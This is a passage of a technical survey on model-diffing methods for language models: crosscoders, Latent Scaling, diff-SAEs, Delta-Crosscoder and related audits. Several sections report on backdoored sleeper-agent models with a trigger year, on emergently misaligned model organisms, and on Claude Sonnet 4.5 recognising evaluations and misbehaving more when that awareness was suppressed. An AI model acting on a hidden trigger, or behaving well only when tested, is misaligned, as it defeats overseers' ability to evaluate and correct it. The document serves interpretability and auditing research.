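If a feature is always either off or at activation 1, β is the strength of the concept times the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present. Suppose such a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 and fires on 100 tokens. In the chat model, the concept is present on all 100 with strength 1, so β is 1. In the base model, it is present on 75 with strength 0.8, so β is 0.6. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is 0.6, and the concept clearly exists in both models, even if the feature's base decoder vector has length zero.

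The researchers use a different target to detect each problem. For shrinkage, the target is the part of the activations that remains after subtracting what every other feature reconstructs. If the concept is still there in the base model, the crosscoder has wrongly dropped it. For decoupling, the target is the reconstructed activations, where a high ratio means that other features already supply the concept. The researchers count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because even a truly new feature overlaps somewhat with others.

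### What the test found in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. By relative decoder norm, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 to the base model. Using Latent Scaling, they found that most of the apparent chat-only features were not chat-specific. They counted a label as false if the ratio was above 0.6, as it was for 2,132 of these features (67%). The number of genuine features depends heavily on the cut-off, since both ratios were below 0.6 for 982 features but below 0.2 for only 13.

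The researchers also looked for decoupled pairs and found 109 in which a chat-only and a base-only feature pointed in almost the same direction. Some pairs often fired together, as expected under decoupling. About 60% fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts identically but use them on different text. These pairs don't explain why Anthropic's counts were equal, because there were only 109 among thousands of exclusive features, and the chat side had more than twice as many features as the base side.

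Other models gave similar results. Across five model pairs, including Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, a medical version of Gemma and a small reasoning model, the L1 crosscoder mislabelled 49.5% to 98.3% of the features it classed as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Kissane and colleagues' independently trained crosscoder showed the same signs of shrinkage and decoupling, though some of its chat-only features appeared genuine.

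These figures cast doubt on the three clean clusters that made the first crosscoder results look promising. A feature's presence in an L1 crosscoder's chat-only cluster is weak evidence that fine-tuning introduced the concept.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues recommended keeping the crosscoder but enforcing sparsity with BatchTopK, a method Bussmann and colleagues had developed for SAEs, instead of an L1 penalty. BatchTopK scores each feature activation in a batch of text by multiplying it by the summed lengths of the feature's decoder vectors, then keeps only the activations with the highest scores. For an average of 100 active features per token in a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps 100,000 activations and sets the rest to zero. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

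Without a penalty on the length of decoder vectors, training does not directly push a weak but useful base-model decoder vector to zero. Decoupling, in which two exclusive features replace one shared feature, also becomes inefficient because it uses two of the limited activations instead of one.

On Gemma, the BatchTopK crosscoder classified only 134 features as exclusive to the chat model, and Latent Scaling identified one of them as mislabeled. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 features with both Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2, which indicates a genuine chat-only feature, while the L1 crosscoder had 13. Many of the 301 were not among the 134, so a strict norm cut-off misses some real differences.

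To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers tried to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. They took a base activation, replaced the base version of selected features with the chat version, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the predicted next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. They did this for 512 chat interactions and looked separately at nine tokens near the start of each response, where the base and chat models differ most.

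For each crosscoder, the researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms and split them into a top and a bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the bottom half did better, reducing the gap from 1.047 to 0.619, while the top half reduced it to 0.740. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. Replacing all features closed about 78% of the early gap with either crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured much the same information, but its relative norms did not show which features mattered.

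Many of the BatchTopK features were interpretable. Some fired on false information, on personal questions to the model, or on different reasons for refusing a request. When the researchers amplified a feature for harmful requests while Gemma processed a question about making cheese, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, but then offered some general information. Several later projects adopted BatchTopK for the same reason, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

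BatchTopK does not remove the competition between features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model gives a total benefit of 1.2, more than an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues let each model select its strongest features separately, they found more chat-only features but no more genuine ones, and decoupling increased. In both of their crosscoders, exclusive features still often fired more frequently than shared ones.

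In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found further evidence of competition using artificial data with 2,048 known concepts. All the BatchTopK crosscoders they tried, including one with designated shared features, learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. Competition and false labels are therefore partly separate problems.

### Limits of the critique

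The critique applies to the L1 loss rather than to crosscoders in general. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already written that other sparsity methods, including Top-K, work easily with a crosscoder, and that they used L1 to keep the explanation simple. Minder and colleagues tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, not Claude, so their error rates can't be applied to Anthropic's experiments. But the Claude experiments used the same kind of penalty, so their results are open to the same doubt until someone runs a comparable test.

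The BatchTopK results also have limits. On the medical and reasoning models, BatchTopK had no false labels because it classed no features as exclusive to the fine-tuned model at the usual norm cut-off. An auditor using that cut-off would have had no such features to examine. Over full responses, the top half of its features closed only about 18% of the gap between base and chat Gemma. The part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered slightly more there than the part it reconstructed.

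Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that Latent Scaling cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. If the base model has a concept but does not represent it on the tokens where the chat-only feature fires, the ratio is near 0, as it would be if the base model lacked the concept entirely. An auditor who found a genuine chat-specific feature for deception, for example, would not know whether fine-tuning had created the concept or led the chat model to use an existing one in new situations.

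## Rival methods, redesigned crosscoders and use in audits, June 2025 to December 2026

BatchTopK made the crosscoder's labels more trustworthy, but most of the dictionary still represented concepts that the two models share. In June 2025, some of the researchers who had developed Latent Scaling subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's to try to remove what the models share, then trained an SAE on the difference.

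### Training an SAE on the difference

This diff-SAE works like an ordinary SAE, except that its input for each token is Δ = hᴮ − hᴬ, where A is again the base model and B the fine-tuned one. Suppose both models represent the topic of a passage with strength 5, and the fine-tuned model also represents a reason to refuse with strength 0.5. If a crosscoder leaves out the topic, its squared error rises by 25 in each model. If it leaves out the reason to refuse, the error rises by only 0.25 in one model, so it is less likely to learn a feature for it. Subtracting the activations cancels out the topic and leaves only the reason to refuse.

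The researchers trained a diff-SAE on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and repeated their earlier test of behaviour, this time adding the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations. The diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the part it had failed to reconstruct closed 30%. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60%, but so did the part it had missed. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap.)

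The difference was larger when the researchers used only the features that Latent Scaling rated as strongly chat-specific. The crosscoder's features then closed 10 to 20% of the gap, while the diff-SAE's closed 40 to 60%. The diff-SAE had many more such features, which could have explained its lead, so the researchers also trained a small one with 2,304 features in total. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its features and 37 to 55% with the chat-specific ones.

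On its own, a diff-SAE can't show whether a feature is new to the fine-tuned model or an old concept that has become stronger, because it receives only the difference between the two models' activations. Subtraction also requires the two activation vectors to have the same length and roughly the same meaning. That holds for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for models that different companies built from scratch.

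In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) found a far larger gap between the two methods on a sleeper agent. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to behave much like Anthropic's coding agent, with the same trigger year and insecure database code. Kumar then scored each feature from 0 to 1 on how well its strongest activations picked out the triggered prompts. At the main layer, the best diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

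A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counts a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, but 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature therefore counts as active on only a quarter of them. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, times one minus the false-positive rate. With precision 1, recall 0.25 and no false positives, that gives 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

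The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret. Kumar used an L1 penalty and acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The penalty as written also omits the lengths of the decoder vectors, so this was not quite the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues designed. Kumar trained both methods on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million in the first open replication of the crosscoder. So little data may have hurt the crosscoder more, since it has to learn everything the two models represent.

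### Reading the difference without a dictionary

For some models, even the SAE was unnecessary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) studied 33 model organisms, which are models given a known unusual behaviour to test detection methods. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six were trained on bad advice in one field, such as medicine or finance, and then misbehaved more widely (emergent misalignment). Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

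The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations, which gave five vectors per model. They interpreted these vectors with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a short prompt and records which words the model predicts, and by using them to steer the model. For the cat-loving model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cosy cat coffee.

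To test how much this reveals, the researchers gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. For more specific descriptions, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

These results also cast doubt on the test models. If a model trained on cake recipes represents baking while it reads the first words of an unrelated web page, it has probably overfitted. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with the base model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but, in two of the three models they tried, better on ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, and when the two were mixed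 in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Some of the models trained on mixed data also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces.

The method is therefore a quick first check on a narrowly fine-tuned model, but success on these organisms is weak evidence of how well it would work on a commercial model with broad, mixed training. The same is true of any diffing method tested only on narrow organisms.

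### Reserving features for each model

Crosscoders keep one clear advantage, which is that they can compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use them for this. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into three parts: features only for model A, features only for model B, and shared features S. Here A and B are two separate models, with neither derived from the other. With Xᴬ and Xᴮ for the exclusive parts, the rebuilt activations are

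ĥᴬ = Σ(i in Xᴬ) fᵢ dᵢᴬ + Σ(i in S) fᵢ dᵢᴬ

ĥᴮ = Σ(i in Xᴮ) fᵢ dᵢᴮ + Σ(i in S) fᵢ dᵢᴮ

A feature in Xᴬ has no decoder vector for model B, so using it for a concept that B also represents does nothing to reduce the reconstruction error on B. Designated shared features set aside capacity for common concepts at a lower sparsity penalty, whereas this design reserves features for the differences. In the main experiments, each model had 5% of the 131,072 features (about 6,550) to itself, and the remaining 90% were shared.

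Models from different companies also split text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. The researchers automatically matched such stretches of text across models and compared the activations at the last token of each.

On artificial data with known concepts, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. However, it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, where a missed feature may be worse than a false lead.

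The researchers first compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen had an exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but it produced propaganda when the researchers amplified this feature and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim that the country was superior. Steering either feature had almost no effect in the other model. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences of this kind.

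The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. GPT-OSS had a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers had not known about. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. When they subtracted it, the model stopped refusing to reproduce copyrighted texts, but mostly invented them instead of reciting them. This is the best evidence so far that a crosscoder can reveal something its users were not looking for. However, Claude had first picked out features that sounded harmful or otherwise concerning, using a list of topics that included censorship, so the search was not entirely open-ended.

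### False leads and variation between runs

Most of the features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, more than 9,000 of them were interpretable, and Claude flagged 602 as worth examining. Most of those 602 concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking or sexual content, and near-duplicates often appeared in both models' exclusive parts. Both models refuse requests on these topics in similar ways, and the researchers suspect that they may produce the same behaviour by different internal means. The design may add to the problem, since training pushes the crosscoder to fill 6,550 places per model however many real differences exist.

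Jiralerspong and Bricken checked exclusivity independently by training a linear map between the two models' activations and using it to transfer each feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered both models and had Claude judge how similar the effects were. The political features received the highest exclusivity score, 5 out of 5. But a random sample of other features with that score includes one for descriptions of hiking trails and one for leap-year calculations, which hardly matter to an auditor. A high score shows that a linear map does not carry the feature's direction over to the other model, but that model may still have the concept.

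The results also varied from run to run. The researchers trained one crosscoder with 1% of the dictionary reserved for each model, one with 3%, and three with 5% that differed only in their random starting point:

| Feature | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | found | found | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | found | found | 2 of 3 runs |
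| Chinese "debt trap" lending | not found | found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Hong Kong's political status | not found | not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Taiwan's status | not found | not found | 2 of 3 runs |

The paper gives the success rate for American exceptionalism as two out of three in one place and four out of five in another. Both are correct, since the first covers only the 5% runs. Deciding whether a run succeeded also takes some judgement, because the matching feature in the 3% run responded to persuasive political rhetoric in general, including strong claims about American achievements. An auditor would need several runs and could still miss something.

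An ordinary crosscoder, trained once for comparison, also learned the Communist Party feature, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm. An auditor who examined the top few hundred features would have missed it, but one who examined 6,550, as the new design requires, would have found it. The clearer advantage of reserved features is that they also captured narrower topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong.

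The design may not help with the problem Anthropic first built the crosscoder to solve. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the researchers again saw "mirror features", similar features that appear on both sides of the comparison. These resemble the puzzling symmetry in Anthropic's results.

### Adding the difference to the crosscoder's loss

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues took up the fine-tuning case in *Delta-Crosscoder*. A narrow change affects few tokens and shifts the activations only slightly, so an ordinary crosscoder can ignore it at almost no cost. Their remedy borrows the diff-SAE's idea. They keep the crosscoder's two reconstructions and add a term for the difference between the models:

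‖(hᴮ − hᴬ) − Σ(i in N) fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

N is the 80% of the dictionary not set aside as shared. The term falls only if these features correctly predict how the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the base model's. The sum excludes shared features, so they can't account for the difference.

The researchers also adapted the training text by having each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then running both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of what it has learned, so the relevant differences appear more often in the data. By default they also included the fine-tuning data where they had it, but they report that leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results.

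*Delta-Crosscoder* tests the method on ten model organisms of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues had used. A test counted as a success if at least one of the three features with the most extreme relative decoder norms was tied to the trained behaviour, both in the text that activated it and under steering. The paper reports success on all ten organisms, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared features. For a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features, it reports five successes in one passage and four in another.

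One organism had learned the false fact that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. Its strongest feature fired on text about cakes, temperatures and ingredients. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model brought up baking in answer to unrelated questions. The original model, which had never seen the false documents, rejected the claim about bakers but endorsed it when the researchers added this feature's direction. The direction can therefore produce the false belief without the fine-tuning, which is stronger evidence than the feature firing on the word "cake".

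The margin of ten to six is not decisive, because a single difficulty with Llama may account for most of it. Six of the ten organisms are emergently misaligned models, three based on Llama and three on Qwen, and the rival's four failures were the three Llama models and the baking model. All ten organisms were also trained narrowly, in a way that leaves traces in plain activation differences. When a language model tried to infer the fine-tuning from each method's output, the new crosscoder did about as well as the plain-difference method on most organisms and worse on the cat-loving one.

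The paper reports a false positive rate of 0% for its own method, but it uses "false positive" to mean a failure to find any relevant feature, which is a miss. A false positive usually means a candidate feature with no connection to the behaviour. The method did produce these, since in most organisms only the highest-ranked of the three candidates affected the behaviour.

A null test checks for false positives more directly. The researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every non-shared feature had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences in this test. But identical copies produce identical activations, which left the added term with no differences to fit. A harder test would compare a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version of it, where real but unimportant differences could be mistaken for important ones.

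### Comparing computation and comparing outputs

All of these methods compare activations, the results of a model's computation. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared part of the computation itself. They kept the base model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, and trained a small sparse network, called an adapter, beside each one to reproduce the changes made by fine-tuning. They compared a mathematics model with a version of it fine-tuned to reason at length. The adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the gain in accuracy, yet only about 8% of their features related directly to reasoning. Removing the 2.4% of features behind hesitation words such as "wait" more than halved the length of answers without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The method does not capture changes to attention,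 the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

An auditor may also be able to compare models without examining their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model list and group the differences. This did about as well as a method that runs the answers through a third model's SAE and looks for features that occur more often in one set. Both methods detected harmful financial advice in a misaligned model, but only the language model detected that that model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

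The SAE in this comparison analysed the models' outputs, not their activations, so the result does not show that a language model can replace a crosscoder. Neither method found that one model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never appeared in the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

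### Diffing in system cards

Anthropic used model diffing in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in 2025. The safety report, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, describes two methods in its discussion of how internal representations changed during training. "Internals based diffing" compares the representations at different points in training. "Logit diff amplification" works on outputs, exaggerating the differences between two models' scores for the next token so that normally rare behaviours appear more often.

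According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the assessment used diffing to track how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, emerged during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic concluded this recognition "grew more salient during training" and affected some of the model's behaviour even when the model did not mention it. The relevant features were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more often, though it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

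This is close to the use Hubinger described in 2019, in which an overseer tracks how training changes a model's concepts. It also gave Anthropic information that behavioural tests alone could not, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

Another Anthropic system card reports on "unsupervised model diffing" as part of its monitoring of internal features, separately from monitoring for features chosen in advance. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 names three interpretability methods that Anthropic tried as practical tools in the alignment assessment: SAE features; attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another; and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The card's summary of the assessment does not mention diffing, although researchers can also use SAE features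 to compare models.
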